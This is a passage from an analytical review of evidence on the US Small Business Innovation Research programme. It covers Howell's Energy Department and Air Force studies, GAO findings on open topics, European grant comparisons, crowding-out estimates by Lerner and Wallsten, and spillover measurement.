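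Howell and Brown (2020), in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, found that wages rose only for employees who had been at the firm before the award, and rose most for those with the longest service. New hires earned less than the firm's average. Their preferred explanation, which a survey of winners supported, is that staff at firms short of cash accept low wages at first and expect more when money arrives. If so, part of the pay increase rewarded earlier work. That may have helped firms keep skilled researchers, but it is different from paying for additional research.

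### Which firms gained most

A firm is financially constrained when it has a worthwhile project but cannot raise the money for it. An award should help such a firm more than one that can fund the project on its own. Howell had no direct measure of financial constraint, so in the 2014 draft she compared groups of firms that investors would probably find easier or harder to assess.

| Firms | Increase in the chance of later venture capital |
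|---|---|
| Under 3 years old | 16.8 points |
| Older than that | 9.2 points |
| Under 10 years old | 13.6 points |
| 10 years or older | 4.7 points |
| Newer technologies, such as solar, wind and geothermal | 18.1 points |
| Established technologies, such as oil, gas and coal | 7.2 points |

Awards also had larger effects when venture capital was scarce nationally. But they had larger effects in cities with a lot of venture capital for their size, especially San Francisco. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and Howell called it a puzzle.

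The results for individual technologies are less reliable than those for age. In the draft, Howell counted vehicles among the established technologies and found little effect there. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups*, a summary of the published article, lists automotive technologies among those that gained most, along with hydropower, carbon capture and efficient buildings. Neither version suggests that awards helped coal or natural gas much.

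Firms that had already won SBIR awards gained less from another. The 2019 report found that winners had about eight times as many citation-weighted patents as losers among firms that had never applied before, but only about one and a half times as many among firms with more than two earlier wins. Each earlier award from the department reduced the effect of a new award on these patents by about 20%.

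Howell thought this supported officials' doubts about "SBIR mills", firms that live largely on repeated awards. She argued that such firms might not want venture capital, but that productive research should still lead to patents. Patents are a reasonable test for energy technology, though a firm can also protect an invention by keeping it secret. Because the main sample leaves out previous winners, the headline results describe the effect of a first award and overstate what the department gets from an award to a regular winner.

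### Did the rankings predict success?

Howell's data show how firms at each rank later performed, so they can be used to check directly whether projects get worse further down an agency's list. After she accounted for the award itself, rank barely predicted a firm's later success. The share of firms that raised venture capital was roughly level across ranks among both losers and winners, with a jump at the cutoff between them.

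Rank did carry some information. In the appendix to the 2017 article, firms in ninth place were clearly less likely to raise venture capital than those near the top, even after allowing for the award, and firms in several other low places showed the same tendency. In the 2019 report, among losers close to the cutoff, higher-ranked firms went on to patent more. So the department could probably have funded the third or fourth firm on a typical list with much the same results as it got from the second, but it should not assume the same of the ninth.

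This also suggests that officials added little by choosing between the leading proposals. Picking winners this early is hard for anyone. Howell cites Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), who found that a well-regarded venture capital firm's scores did not predict which proposals would succeed either. But officials may still have helped by rejecting hopeless applications, since Howell describes the ranked firms as those the department considered fundable. Reviewers also judged scientific merit, which sales and venture capital funding don't measure.

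Firms with more earlier SBIR awards from other agencies tended to rank slightly higher, even though the department's award did less for them. That preference is counterproductive if the aim is to pay for research that would not otherwise happen.

### The weak results for Phase II

Most SBIR money goes to Phase II, where Howell found much less effect. A Phase II award of up to $1 million had no measurable effect on venture capital, employment, payroll or revenue. The award roughly doubled citation-weighted patents among firms that had not won before, but this estimate fell to about 1.4 times when she analysed both phases together. The estimate also lost statistical significance when she included earlier winners.

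The Phase II comparison is weaker than the Phase I comparison. Many competitions had two or fewer Phase II applicants, so in the 2019 report Howell compared winners with losers without controlling for rank. If the department chose the stronger firms, this comparison would overstate the awards' effect, which makes the lack of an effect on growth more striking.

However, many of the most successful firms were missing from the comparison because they never applied for Phase II. About 37% of Phase I winners didn't apply. Of these, 19% raised venture capital within two years of their first award, compared with 8% of those who applied and won and 9% of those who applied and lost. Some were no longer eligible because outside investors had bought more than half the company. Others told Howell that the paperwork wasn't worth it once they had private money. An SBIR application can occupy one or two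 employees full time for two months. Firms also dropped out because they had changed their plans, and presumably because some ideas had failed.

The Phase II estimate therefore applies to firms that still wanted government money after Phase I, and can't show what $1 million would have done for the firms that left. Phase II also pays for later-stage demonstrations, and a firm preparing a product for sale may have less reason to file new patents.

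Howell nevertheless estimates that the department would have generated far more patents and venture investment by spending its Phase II money on Phase I awards. In 2012 it spent $112 million on 111 Phase II awards and $38 million on 257 Phase I awards, so the Phase II money would have paid for about 750 more Phase I awards. She presents this as a thought experiment and warns that some firms apply for Phase I only because Phase II might follow.

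An extra 750 awards would also roughly quadruple the number of Phase I winners. In a typical competition, the department would then fund six or seven firms out of 11 instead of one or two, and her evidence that rank hardly matters is weaker for firms ranked that low. The evidence better supports a smaller shift towards Phase I and towards young firms applying for the first time.

### Did the money or the endorsement matter?

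An award could help a firm attract investors in several ways. Investors might treat it as an expert endorsement, which economists call certification. The cash might let the founders raise outside money without giving up too much of the company. Or the firm might spend the award on a prototype or test that showed investors the technology worked.

Howell favours the prototype explanation. If officials' rankings barely predict success, a rational investor can learn little about a firm's quality from an award. Nearly all of the about 30 investors she interviewed said they gave an SBIR award little weight as a signal. If cash alone were enough, Phase II should have had a much larger effect than Phase I, since it pays several times as much.

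Howell also found that winners patented more within three years even when they had raised no venture capital, which suggests that the awards paid for real technical work. One winner, Oscilla Power in Seattle, used its Phase I award in 2011 to model and test equipment for generating electricity from ocean waves. It raised $1.6 million from investors that November, and its chief executive told Howell that the test results had helped.

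The size of the award also seems to have mattered. Howell estimated that awards of $100,000 in 2008 and 2009 raised the chance of venture capital by 8.6 percentage points, while awards of $150,000 in the next two years raised it by 18 points. If the awards helped mainly as endorsements, their size should have made little difference. But the two periods also differed in other ways, including a surge of federal stimulus spending on energy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

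This is largely an argument by elimination, and Howell accepts that she cannot rule out certification. Investors may trust an award even if they shouldn't. The case against both alternatives also relies partly on the weak Phase II result, which may reflect which firms stayed in the programme.

The European Union's SME Instrument, modelled on SBIR and launched in 2014 for small and medium-sized firms, offers a cleaner test. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) covers 14,904 applications from more than 40 countries, of which 719 won grants of between €0.5 million and €2.5 million. Four outside experts scored each proposal. Firms that scored well enough but missed out because the budget ran short received a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, but no money. They did no better afterwards than other unsuccessful applicants.

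The seal is a public endorsement without funding, so this is direct evidence against the certification explanation, at least in Europe. Investors might still take an endorsement more seriously when a government backs it with cash. In a 2024 study in the Review of Economics and Statistics, Santoleri and colleagues compared winners with near-losers, as Howell did, and found that the grants more than doubled the likelihood of later private equity investment and raised citation-weighted patents by 15% to 31%. Winning firms also grew faster and failed less often. As in the United States, younger and smaller firms gained most.

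However, the European results do not support Howell's preference for small early awards. The SME Instrument also offered €50,000 for feasibility work, and Santoleri and colleagues found that these grants had no effect on firms' performance. They suggest that the sums were too small and the work too far from the market. The grants that succeeded averaged €1.6 million, closer to an American Phase II award. By contrast, Levratto and Quignon (2021), in *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect*, compared recipients of European funding with similar firms and found that proof-of-concept grants increased patenting and helped firms borrow. They interpret the grants as a signal to lenders. Their method is less reliable than a comparison at a cutoff because it depends on matching the firms on everything that matters.

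Application rules may explain part of the contrast. European firms could apply directly for the larger grant, whereas most American firms had to win Phase I first. The European programme therefore did not lose many of its most promising applicants to private investors before making the larger award. This is another reason to doubt that large awards are ineffective in themselves.

### From energy firms to the set-aside as a whole

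A regression discontinuity estimate is most reliable for firms near the cutoff, which are also the firms a small change in the required share would affect. But the department runs only a small part of SBIR, and it does not buy the technologies it supports. Energy start-ups also need more capital and time than the software companies that venture capitalists often prefer, so an early award may matter more to them than to firms in other fields. Howell suggested repeating the analysis at NIH and NSF, and researchers have since applied the method to the Air Force.

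The estimates also cover only outcomes at the firms that applied. Cohen et al. (2026) report that the department's SBIR and STTR projects can stimulate complementary innovation at other companies. If so, comparing winners with losers misses part of the benefit, and any gain to the losers would make the award look less effective than it was. In Europe, Santoleri and colleagues found that grants led more new firms to form in the same region and line of work.

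The method also leaves out the research that the set-aside displaced. The department's ranked lists contain only SBIR applicants, so Howell could compare a firm that received $150,000 with a similar firm that didn't, but not with a project the money would otherwise have supported.

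## Agency-set topics and open topics at the Air Force

Unlike the Department of Energy, the Air Force may buy the technologies it supports. In 2018 it began running open topics, in which firms choose the problem, alongside its conventional agency-set topics. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025, compared winners with near-losers in both kinds of competition. Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell again served as an unpaid government employee to do the research.

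### How the two competitions differed

From May 2018, the Air Force invited proposals three times a year, each time with many conventional topics and one open topic. Conventional topics could be very narrow. In one, the Air Force sought an electrically conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft, and in another, a way to measure the condition of high-impedance resistive materials. The open topic gave no technical direction. Its applicants had to find a possible customer within the Air Force and show that they could develop something that customer might buy.

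Open awards were also smaller. A Phase I award paid about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months under a conventional topic. The review process was the same for both. Three officials independently scored the technology, the team and the commercial potential, and the Air Force funded the proposals with the highest totals until the money ran out. Winners' and losers' individual scores often overlapped, so one official could rarely decide whether a firm won.

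The data cover 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms between 2003 and 2019, with some years missing. The main sample is 2,283 firms that applied in 2017–2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,227 entered conventional topics and 1,056 entered open ones. Follow-up ran until January 2023, at least 37 months after the last award.

The sample contains 328 conventional competitions but only six open ones. A conventional topic drew about 14 proposals on average, and roughly one in six won. An open topic drew about 275, and nearly half won. To compare the two, the authors estimated a single equation, shown here in simplified form:

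outcome = β₁ × award + β₂ × award × open + rank terms + topic effect + error

"Open" is 1 for an open topic and 0 for a conventional one. The effect of winning is therefore β₁ for a conventional award and β₁ + β₂ for an open award. The other terms work as in the energy study.

### What each kind of award did

The table gives the effect of winning in percentage points. The middle columns cover the main sample, and the last two cover every proposal in the data, including those from firms that had won before.

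| Outcome | Conventional, main sample | Open, main sample | Conventional, all proposals | Open, all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-SBIR defence contract above $50,000 | −8.6 | +11.4 | −2.0 | +7.4 |
| Venture capital | −0.6 | +11.8 | +0.4 | +11.2 |
| Any patent | −8.7 | +8.9 | −1.5 | +9.5 |
| Patent of above-median originality | −1.4 | +7.0 | −2.5 | +6.6 |
| More than one later SBIR award | +9.3 | −0.7 | +3.2 | −3.5 |

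A patent counts as original here if it cites earlier patents from a wide range of fields. The effects of open awards are large relative to the averages, since only 17% of firms in the main sample later won a non-SBIR defence contract, 9% raised venture capital and 11% obtained a patent. The article's introduction gives the venture capital effect as 178% of the average, but the results table implies about 128%.

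Conventional awards showed no positive effect on contracts, venture capital or patents. The estimate for contracts is imprecise in the main sample, with a margin of error running from a loss of about 24 points to a gain of 7. Including all the proposals makes the margin much narrower and leaves room for a gain of only about half a point. Conventional awards made between 2003 and 2016 also showed no benefit. Those firms had many years to show results and faced no competition from open topics, so neither a lack of time nor the arrival of the open programme explains the result.

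Winning a conventional award did make a firm more likely to win further SBIR awards. The estimated increase is 9.3 points, which is only weakly significant, but there is strong evidence of a 5.7-point increase before 2017. The authors call this lock-in, and the department regards it as a fault. It might also mean that the Air Force wanted more work on a problem it had chosen, but then some of the firms should eventually have won ordinary contracts too.

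The authors treat a later contract as evidence that the military adopted the technology, but they could match contracts only to firms, not to projects, so a later contract may not have come from the funded project. The link is clearer in some of their examples than in others. Ascendant Engineering Solutions won a conventional award in 2016 to work on gimbals, a type of pivoting mount, and a $7.5 million contract for gimbals in 2018. Aevum, which designs drone-launched rockets, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September, before a three-month study would normally have ended. Anduril, a defence start-up that already had venture capital, won a $50,000 open award in 2019 and at least $756 million in military contracts through 2023, but it would be hard to credit much of that total to the award.

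Comparing winners with near-losers should remove most of this problem, because a near-loser could also have won an unrelated contract. But there were only six open competitions, so one unusual competition could affect the results. The authors repeated the analysis using only the two ranks on each side of the cutoff and found similar effects. For open topics, that check covers about 24 firms, four from each competition, unless tied firms shared a rank.

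Open awards had larger effects than conventional ones worth three times as much. The authors think this is because an open award gave a firm time to find a military customer, which it could then show to investors. It also gave the firm a chance at Phase II, where awards averaged about $830,000. In later open rounds, the Air Force offered to match outside money in Phase II, which gave firms a direct reason to raise it. Matching increased venture capital, but the authors found that open awards also increased it in rounds without matching.

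### Different firms or better ideas?

Open topics may have produced this result by attracting start-ups that would have made good use of any award. If so, the Air Force could keep writing its own topics and recruit more start-ups to answer them. But if the result came from firms proposing useful ideas that no official would have thought to request, the Air Force would have to change the topics.

Nearly 10% of applicants to open topics had already raised venture capital, compared with 2% of applicants to conventional topics. Open-topic applicants were also more likely to be based around San Francisco, Boston or New York, and less likely to have held a defence contract.

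The authors first adjusted for each firm's age, size and technology, and the results barely changed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the adjustment accounts for start-ups being more likely to raise money in general, but not for any greater benefit they get from an award.

The advantage of open over conventional awards differed by firm age. In raising venture capital, it was 22 points among firms younger than the median of four years and close to zero among older firms. In winning defence contracts, it was 16 points among younger firms and 29 among older ones. Youth may therefore explain much of the venture capital result, but it does not explain the contract result.

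The estimates by firm size are too erratic to support strong conclusions. Among firms with more than the median of five employees, winning a conventional award appeared to reduce the chance of a defence contract by 31 percentage points. A real effect that large is hard to believe, but this estimate accounts for most of the gap between open and conventional awards for those firms.

Another test covered only conventional topics, some of which were broader than others. The authors used software to turn each proposal's abstract into a set of numbers, then measured how much the proposals for each topic varied. They counted a topic as broader if its proposals varied more. The applicants to broad and narrow topics looked much alike, so differences between firms should matter less in this test.

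Winning in one of the narrower topics reduced the chance of a later patent by 3.4 percentage points, while winning in the broadest third raised it by about 4. Original and highly cited patents followed the same pattern. This weakens the case for conventional topics, because their supporters had used patents as a main argument for keeping them. The evidence for contracts was weaker and lost statistical significance with added controls. Breadth made no clear difference to venture capital. The measure of breadth is imperfect, because proposals may vary when a problem has many possible solutions, even if the agency words it narrowly.

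Among the 507 firms that had applied to conventional topics before trying an open one, winning an open award raised the chance of a defence contract by 16 percentage points and of an original patent by 9. The effect on venture capital was 6 points and was not significant after controls. Conventional awards had almost no effect on firms in this group. This is the best evidence that openness itself matters, since these firms were willing to enter both kinds of competition. They may still have turned to the open topic only when they had an idea that suited it, but allowing such ideas is the purpose of an open topic.

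The abstract of an earlier working paper also lists a comparison with two other reform programmes, which attracted similar firms but set specific topics. The accepted article relies on the other tests. Howell, summarizing the research in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* for the National Bureau of Economic Research, concluded that the choice of firms and the freedom to propose ideas both contributed. That seems right, but the evidence that openness itself helped is reasonably good for patents and contracts and thin for venture capital.

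### What GAO found across the agencies

When Congress required open topics across the Defense Department in 2022, it used the Air Force programme as the model and told GAO to compare open topics with conventional ones. GAO's first report, in 2023, found that about 40% of awards in fiscal 2019–2021 came from open topics. Its third, *Small Business Research Programs* (GAO 2025), covers more than 33,000 awards from fiscal 2019 to 2023. By 2023 the open share had reached about half, $2.2 billion of $4.5 billion. Four agencies used only open topics, four used only conventional ones, and three used both.

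At the three agencies that used both, open topics were harder to win in 2023.

| Agency | Open proposals that won | Conventional proposals that won |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | 16% | 24% |
| Energy | 17% | 31% |
| Health and Human Services | 19% | 28% |

Open topics also brought in more first-time winners at all three. GAO concluded that open topics may increase competition. However, Defense and Energy officials told GAO that proposals for open topics do not always fit an agency's priorities, which would lower the award rate without making competition stronger.

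In the Air Force study, conventional topics were harder to win than open ones. Nearly half of the open proposals won awards in 2018 and 2019, so fierce competition cannot explain why the open awards did well. The Defense Department's open topics had become much more selective by 2023, so the results might be different now.

GAO found no clear trend across agencies on other measures. Firms owned by women, veterans or disadvantaged people received 29% of open awards and 21% of conventional awards at Defense, but 17% of open awards and 25% of conventional awards at Health and Human Services. Conventional projects were more likely than open ones to move from Phase I to Phase II at Defense, open projects were more likely to at Energy, and there was no significant difference at Health and Human Services.

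These mixed results are consistent with the Air Force study because GAO measured a different outcome. It judged the records of Phase III sales and contracts too unreliable to use, so it counted progress to Phase II, which is another SBIR award. Conventional topics look better at Defense on that measure, but Howell and colleagues would count some of the same awards as lock-in.

The labels are also unreliable. GAO's analysts hid the agency names and labels on 999 topics from 2023, then scored how tightly each one defined the problem, the technology and its stage of development. They rated more than half of the Defense Department's open topics "somewhat narrow", as they did almost all of its conventional ones. They rated 11 of the Environmental Protection Agency's 18 conventional topics as broad, including one that invited any technology to improve the recycling system. The SBA had never defined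 "open" or "conventional" topics. GAO recommended that it do so, and the SBA agreed.

A Defense office can therefore meet the 2022 requirement with a topic that is labeled open but is actually narrow. The inconsistent labels also make any benefit of openness harder to detect in data from several agencies, because some "open" awards were narrow and some "conventional" ones were broad.

### The case for agency-set topics

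The Defense Department might need a better sensor for a missile interceptor. Because such a sensor has no private market, even one that works perfectly may never attract venture capital, and the firm that develops it may keep the design secret instead of patenting it.

An open topic might not produce a proposal for the sensor. The Air Force encouraged open applicants to adapt products they were already developing for private markets, and a firm outside the military may not know what a missile interceptor lacks. A Homeland Security official told GAO that when an agency specifies a problem, it may receive several solutions and can pick the best, but an open topic will probably bring only one proposal for any particular problem. Some small firms also told GAO that narrow topics were useful because they signalled that a customer might already exist.

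Defence contracts are a fairer measure than venture capital of work on problems that only the military has. If winners under conventional topics were solving such problems, they should have gone on to sell more to the military than the near-losers did. The paper found no sign of this.

However, the contract data could have missed some of the benefit, because they cover only contracts that firms hold directly with the department, and a small company's part often reaches the military through a larger contractor. On the ten largest contracts held by the leading defence companies, subcontractors received about a quarter of the value. The authors also assume that SBIR research is of no use to the military unless a contract follows. But a feasibility study that shows a coating will not work can save the Air Force from buying it, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

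The study also provides less evidence about missile defence than about technology with civilian uses. In an analysis of all the proposals, leaving out firms known to be in aerospace and defence raised the advantage of open awards in winning military contracts from 9 to 16 points. The authors suggest that open topics suit modular products with many possible users, rather than platforms such as nuclear submarines. The Air Force planned to keep about a fifth of the money for conventional topics.

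An agency can also choose the field without specifying the product. Energy Department topics often cover a whole area, such as geothermal technology or the manufacture of solar equipment. "Opening up Military Innovation" gives this as one reason why Howell found strong effects there and none from the Air Force's conventional awards. The results from the broader Air Force topics support this explanation, at least for patents. So the evidence is stronger against narrow specifications than against agencies choosing the subject. When a need has no private market, an agency still has good reason to name the problem, but it should let firms choose the solution wherever it can.

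## Whether awards add research or replace private money

An agency that must show Congress good results can do so by funding projects that would have succeeded anyway. *Evaluating the Small Business Innovation Research Program*, Lerner and Kegler's review of the early evidence, describes how officials can choose the firms most likely to do well and later claim credit for their success, even if the award made little difference.

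SBIR's rules do little to discourage awards that replace private money. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, an article for the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, Wallsten pointed out that the rules have managers look for technical merit and commercial potential, much as a private investor would. Outside funding commitments help a firm win Phase II, although they suggest that the firm could raise money elsewhere. In 1992 GAO noted that Defense projects reached the market less often than other agencies' did, and asked whether the department should put more emphasis on private sales. Wallsten replied that a manager could get better results in the next evaluation by choosing safer projects.

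To see how large the problem could be, suppose an agency has 20 proposals and money for 10. Without the agency, private investors would fund the 10 most promising and turn down the rest.

| Agency's choice (invented figures) | Successes it can report | Successes among the same projects without it | Successes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 most promising | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The other 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

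If the agency funds the most promising proposals, it can report an 80% success rate without directly adding any research, because investors would have funded those proposals anyway. It might still help indirectly if the investors spend the money they saved on the other 10 proposals, but those projects would not appear in the agency's records.

Additional research is not always worth paying for, either. In the second row, seven of the 10 projects fail, so the research is worth funding only if the three successes are worth more to society than all 10 projects cost. The case for a subsidy is strongest when a project would bring large benefits to other people but little profit to the firm.

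### What firms said they would have done

For its 1989 report, GAO sent questionnaires to the firms behind 1,406 SBIR projects from fiscal 1983 to 1985, asking whether they would have undertaken the projects without SBIR. Firms said they definitely or probably would not have undertaken 64% of the projects and definitely or probably would have undertaken 16%. They were uncertain about the other 20%.

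GAO then compared the results of the projects that had finished Phase II.

| Result reported by the firm | Would not have gone ahead without SBIR | All other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the research | 46% | 55% |
| Preparing papers | 43% | 37% |
| Applied for a patent, not yet received | 26% | 23% |
| Received a patent | 19% | 19% |
| Testing the market | 17% | 14% |
| Selling the results | 20% | 34% |

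The auditors concluded that SBIR was encouraging innovation that might not have happened otherwise, and the patent figures fit that view. But firms were much more likely to be selling the results of projects they might have done without the award, so an agency that chose projects for their sales prospects would tend to favor those that needed its money less.

The 64% figure probably overstates how much research SBIR added. Firms hoping for another award have little reason to say they could have managed without the last one, and Lerner and Kegler note that many executives of small technology companies had organized to lobby for the programme's renewal. Other firms, such as biotechnology companies, may have had a motive to play down NIH's help, because the press and Congress had attacked "give-aways" of publicly funded research.

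GAO asked about individual projects, not all of a firm's research, so even honest answers could overstate how much research the awards added. A company with five engineers might truthfully say that it would not have built a sensor for the Navy without SBIR. But if those engineers would otherwise have spent the year on a company-funded medical device, the award changed what they worked on without increasing the amount of research. Without the awards, firms might also have done some of the projects later or on a smaller scale, or a competitor might have done them.

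The 16% figure is easier to believe because those firms were admitting something that could weaken the case for the programme. The true share of projects that could have gone ahead with other money is probably at least that high.

Firms also told GAO that they were continuing research on 34% of the projects that had not received Phase II funding. These projects had already received Phase I awards, and the work may have continued on a much smaller scale.

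### Lerner's evidence on growth

*The Government as Venture Capitalist* (Lerner, 1999) compared award winners with similar firms instead of relying on what winners said. It followed 1,435 firms across both groups for a decade. Winners grew significantly faster in sales and employment and were more likely to attract venture capital.

The advantage appeared only among firms in regions with substantial venture capital activity, and it was much stronger in high-technology industries. Winning several awards did not improve a firm's performance further. If the money itself had caused the growth, a firm with five awards should have done better than a firm with one, unless repeat winners were weaker in some other way.

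Lerner thought certification might explain this. If so, one award would be enough to reassure investors, and it would matter most in high-technology industries, where outsiders find firms hard to assess. If officials were simply picking winners, he argued, awards should have predicted growth best in low-technology industries, where success is easier to foresee, but he found the opposite.

This argument depends on officials being no better than other people at judging advanced technology. Government scientists may know a good deal about it, so they could have been choosing the firms most likely to succeed in those industries. The later evidence from the Energy Department and the European Union also suggests that endorsement without money does little for a firm.

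Lerner's study, like other matching studies, could not account for differences missing from the data, such as the quality of an idea. Lerner and Kegler acknowledge that it is hard to separate the effect of an award from the effect of selecting better firms. They add that growth is a private benefit, so the public gained little if an awardee grew only by taking customers from a rival.

### Wallsten's evidence on research spending

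In *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, Wallsten (2000) examined whether firms cut their own research spending when they won awards. A simple comparison could not answer this, because firms that do more research also tend to win more awards. He needed an instrumental variable, which here means something that affected how many awards a firm won but was unrelated to how innovative it was.

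The set-aside itself provided one. Because agencies must spend their SBIR budgets, a firm whose work suits an agency with a large budget has more awards to compete for than an equally good firm whose work suits a small one. Wallsten therefore used the total SBIR budget of the agencies from which each firm could win. In simplified form, he estimated two equations together:

number of awards = a × SBIR budget available + b × firm characteristics + error

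R&D spending in 1992 = c × number of awards + d × R&D spending in 1990 + e × firm characteristics + error

The first equation predicts how many Phase II awards a firm would win. The second uses that prediction to estimate c, the change in a firm's own research spending for each award.

Wallsten's data covered 513 firms involved in SBIR from 1990 to 1992, including some that won nothing. He first ran a similar analysis of employment. In an ordinary regression, each award was associated with about 2% more employees in 1993. When he used the instrument, the estimate fell to about 1% and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that awards went to firms that were already growing, rather than causing the growth.

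Wallsten had only 81 observations of research spending, all from publicly traded companies, because other firms do not have to disclose it. Each Phase II award reduced a company's own R&D spending by about $530,000. Since an award was worth about $500,000 at the time, he concluded that SBIR money had displaced private money dollar for dollar.

That conclusion is more precise than the data allow. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly $80,000 to $980,000 per award, so an award could have displaced anywhere from less than a fifth of its value to nearly twice its value. Wallsten also compared the whole value of an award, which normally pays for up to two years' work, with the change in a single year's spending.

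The instrument may also be partly related to firms' research plans. The Defense Department has by far the largest SBIR budget, and firms that worked for it in 1992 faced a shrinking market after the Cold War. If they cut research for that reason, the method could make their SBIR awards look like the cause.

### Why the two studies disagree

Lerner's awardees could have grown faster even if Wallsten was right about research spending. A firm that receives $500,000 for research it had already planned can spend its own $500,000 on a factory or a sales team. The firm will then grow, but the country will have no more research than before.

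The two economists also studied different companies. More than 98% of the SBIR firms in Lerner's research were privately held when they won their first award, while Wallsten's estimate for R&D comes entirely from publicly traded firms. A publicly traded company with an established research budget has private money that an award can replace, while a small start-up may have very little.

A short-term fall in a start-up's private spending can also be misleading. In another hypothetical case, a firm has $1 million in the bank and a laboratory that costs $500,000 a year to run, so it can afford two years of research. If it wins a $500,000 award, it spends the government's money in the first year and its own in the next two. Its own spending falls by $500,000 in the first year, which looks like complete crowding out, but the award has paid for a third year of research.

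Lerner and Kegler similarly object that a small firm built around one key scientist often can't speed up a project by hiring more people, so the firm may be sensible to use an award to postpone its next search for capital. This objection is weaker for the publicly traded companies in Wallsten's data, which could usually expand a research team more easily.

Comparing firms just above and below a funding cutoff addresses some of these problems. Wallsten had recommended such comparisons, urging agencies to publish the names of "near-winners" so that researchers could see whether those firms found private money. He preferred the economist Adam Jaffe's proposal to decide a few cases at random, funding some proposals that officials had rejected and refusing some that they had approved. He thought both supporters and opponents of the programme would resist a rigorous test because they feared it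 would contradict their position.

Howell's later results make it unlikely that Energy Department awards completely replaced private research spending at first-time winners. But Howell measured venture capital and patents, which are only indirect evidence of research spending, so this was not a direct test of Wallsten's estimate.

Repeat awards may explain part of the difference between Howell's and Wallsten's results. Howell's main sample left out firms that had won before, which gained less from another award. Wallsten's sample included such firms, and 61 of its 513 had each won more than ten awards in three years.

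Crowding out therefore seems more likely among established firms with regular SBIR income than among young firms applying for the first time. Wallsten's dollar-for-dollar estimate is a serious reason for concern about the established firms, but it is based on 81 observations from publicly traded companies in the early 1990s, so it can't be applied to the whole programme.

### Where private money is already plentiful

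Joshua Gans and Scott Stern (2003) found that SBIR projects performed best in industries that already attracted a lot of venture capital. If SBIR mainly filled gaps left by investors, its best results might instead be expected in industries where venture capital is scarce, because many good proposals there would have no other source of money.

One explanation is that some industries offer better opportunities. A firm that can protect its invention and find customers appeals to investors and is also likely to succeed with public money. If so, an agency that looks for successful projects will compete with venture capitalists for them.

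However, Gans and Stern show where funded projects did well, not where awards made the most difference. Strong performance does not prove that investors would have paid for the same projects. Turning a government-funded prototype into a product may require private money, so awards could have more effect where investors are nearby. Lerner's regional results and Howell's finding of larger effects around San Francisco both fit this explanation.

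More recent data suggest that SBIR and early venture capital usually support different firms. In *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) assembled records on 10,603 businesses that had received SBIR awards or seed investments (small, early venture investments in new companies) and found that only 1% had received both.

SBIR and venture-backed firms were similar in age and size when they received the money. The median SBIR firm was four years old with five employees, and the median venture-backed firm was three years old with three. SBIR firms later had about 15% less revenue and 15% fewer employees than venture-backed firms, but they produced around three times as many patents and won nearly eight times as much in federal contracts. The patent gap is small in absolute terms, at 0.4 extra patents per firm per year.

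The small overlap makes it less likely that SBIR mostly pays for start-ups that seed investors would otherwise have funded. It isn't proof, because a firm with an award may stop looking for investors, which would also keep the overlap small. Myers and colleagues caution that their comparison mixes the effects of the money with differences between the firms that sought it.

The lapse of 2025–26 could provide a better test, because agencies stopped making new awards for reasons unrelated to the quality of firms' ideas. Awards had been replacing private money if firms that would probably have won them continued the same research with private money, and adding research if the work stopped. Cohen, Feldman and Stern argue in Issues in Science and Technology (summer 2026) that such interruptions harm firms' planning, but they do not estimate how much research was lost.

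Such a study would need to follow firms for several years, because a company might use savings to survive a six-month gap even if it could not replace SBIR money permanently.

### State matching money and jobs

Some states automatically add their own money when a local firm wins a federal SBIR award, so two firms with similar federal awards can receive different totals depending on their state. Because the states do not hold another competition, researchers can use this difference to study the effect of the extra money.

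Lauren Lanahan, an economist at the University of Oregon, has used these programmes in several studies. *Do Public R&D Subsidies Produce Jobs?* (Lanahan, Joshi and Johnson, 2021) found no significant effect on employment. In a 2025 review that shares two authors with that study, Myers and colleagues say that such research has generally found no job gains, although it has found increases in winners' innovative efforts.

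This may be compatible with Howell's finding that Phase I awards increased employment, because she estimates the effect of winning an award, while the state programmes show the effect of more money for firms that have already won. An award might pay for the test that convinces an investor, after which an extra $50,000 would make little difference to hiring. Her finding that Phase II had no measurable effect on employment is consistent with this explanation. The studies also cover different agencies and firms, which could explain their different results just as well.

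Firms attribute few jobs directly to SBIR projects. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Small Business Innovation Research Program* cites work by Link and Scott in which firms retained, on average, fewer than two employees per project because of the technology they had developed. The article describes award winners' longer-term growth as substantial, but Lerner's study shows that it is difficult to know how much of that growth an award caused.

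Jobs are a poor measure of additional research. Creating them is not one of the programme's four goals, and a firm can do more research by keeping the same scientists employed for longer.

### Benefits to other firms

Other firms may learn from an award winner's research, improve on it or use it in a different product. Economists call these benefits spillovers. A private investor has little reason to pay for them, so they are one of the main arguments for government support.

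Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, measured spillovers from Energy Department awards. They followed patents across whole fields of technology rather than using the common method of tracing citations, which misses cases where an inventor uses an idea without citing its source. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* explains the method, using an earlier version of the study that covers fiscal 2006 to 2017.

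They first compared the wording of the department's SBIR topics with the abstracts of existing patents in more than 10,000 classes, many of them very narrow. For example, if a topic on battery materials used the same distinctive words as patents in a particular class, they linked the topic's funding to that class. They then estimated how patenting in each class changed with the amount invested in it, counting patents by any inventor.

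The department might have favoured fields that were already about to grow quickly, which could have distorted the results. Myers and Lanahan used state matching money to avoid this. If batteries and wind turbines each receive $1 million from the department, but more of the battery firms happen to be in states that match awards, battery research gets extra money. If battery patents then rise by more, the extra money is the likely reason.

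The appendix gives the estimated cost of one more patent, which depends on whose patents are counted. The left-hand cost column counts only patents very close to the department's topics, while the right-hand column also counts more distantly related ones.

| Patents counted | Cost per patent, close match | Cost per patent, loose match |
|---|---|---|
| Award winners only | $3.52 million | $1.05 million |
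| Plus others in the same cities | $5.18 million | $0.71 million |
| Plus the rest of the same states | $1.91 million | $0.24 million |
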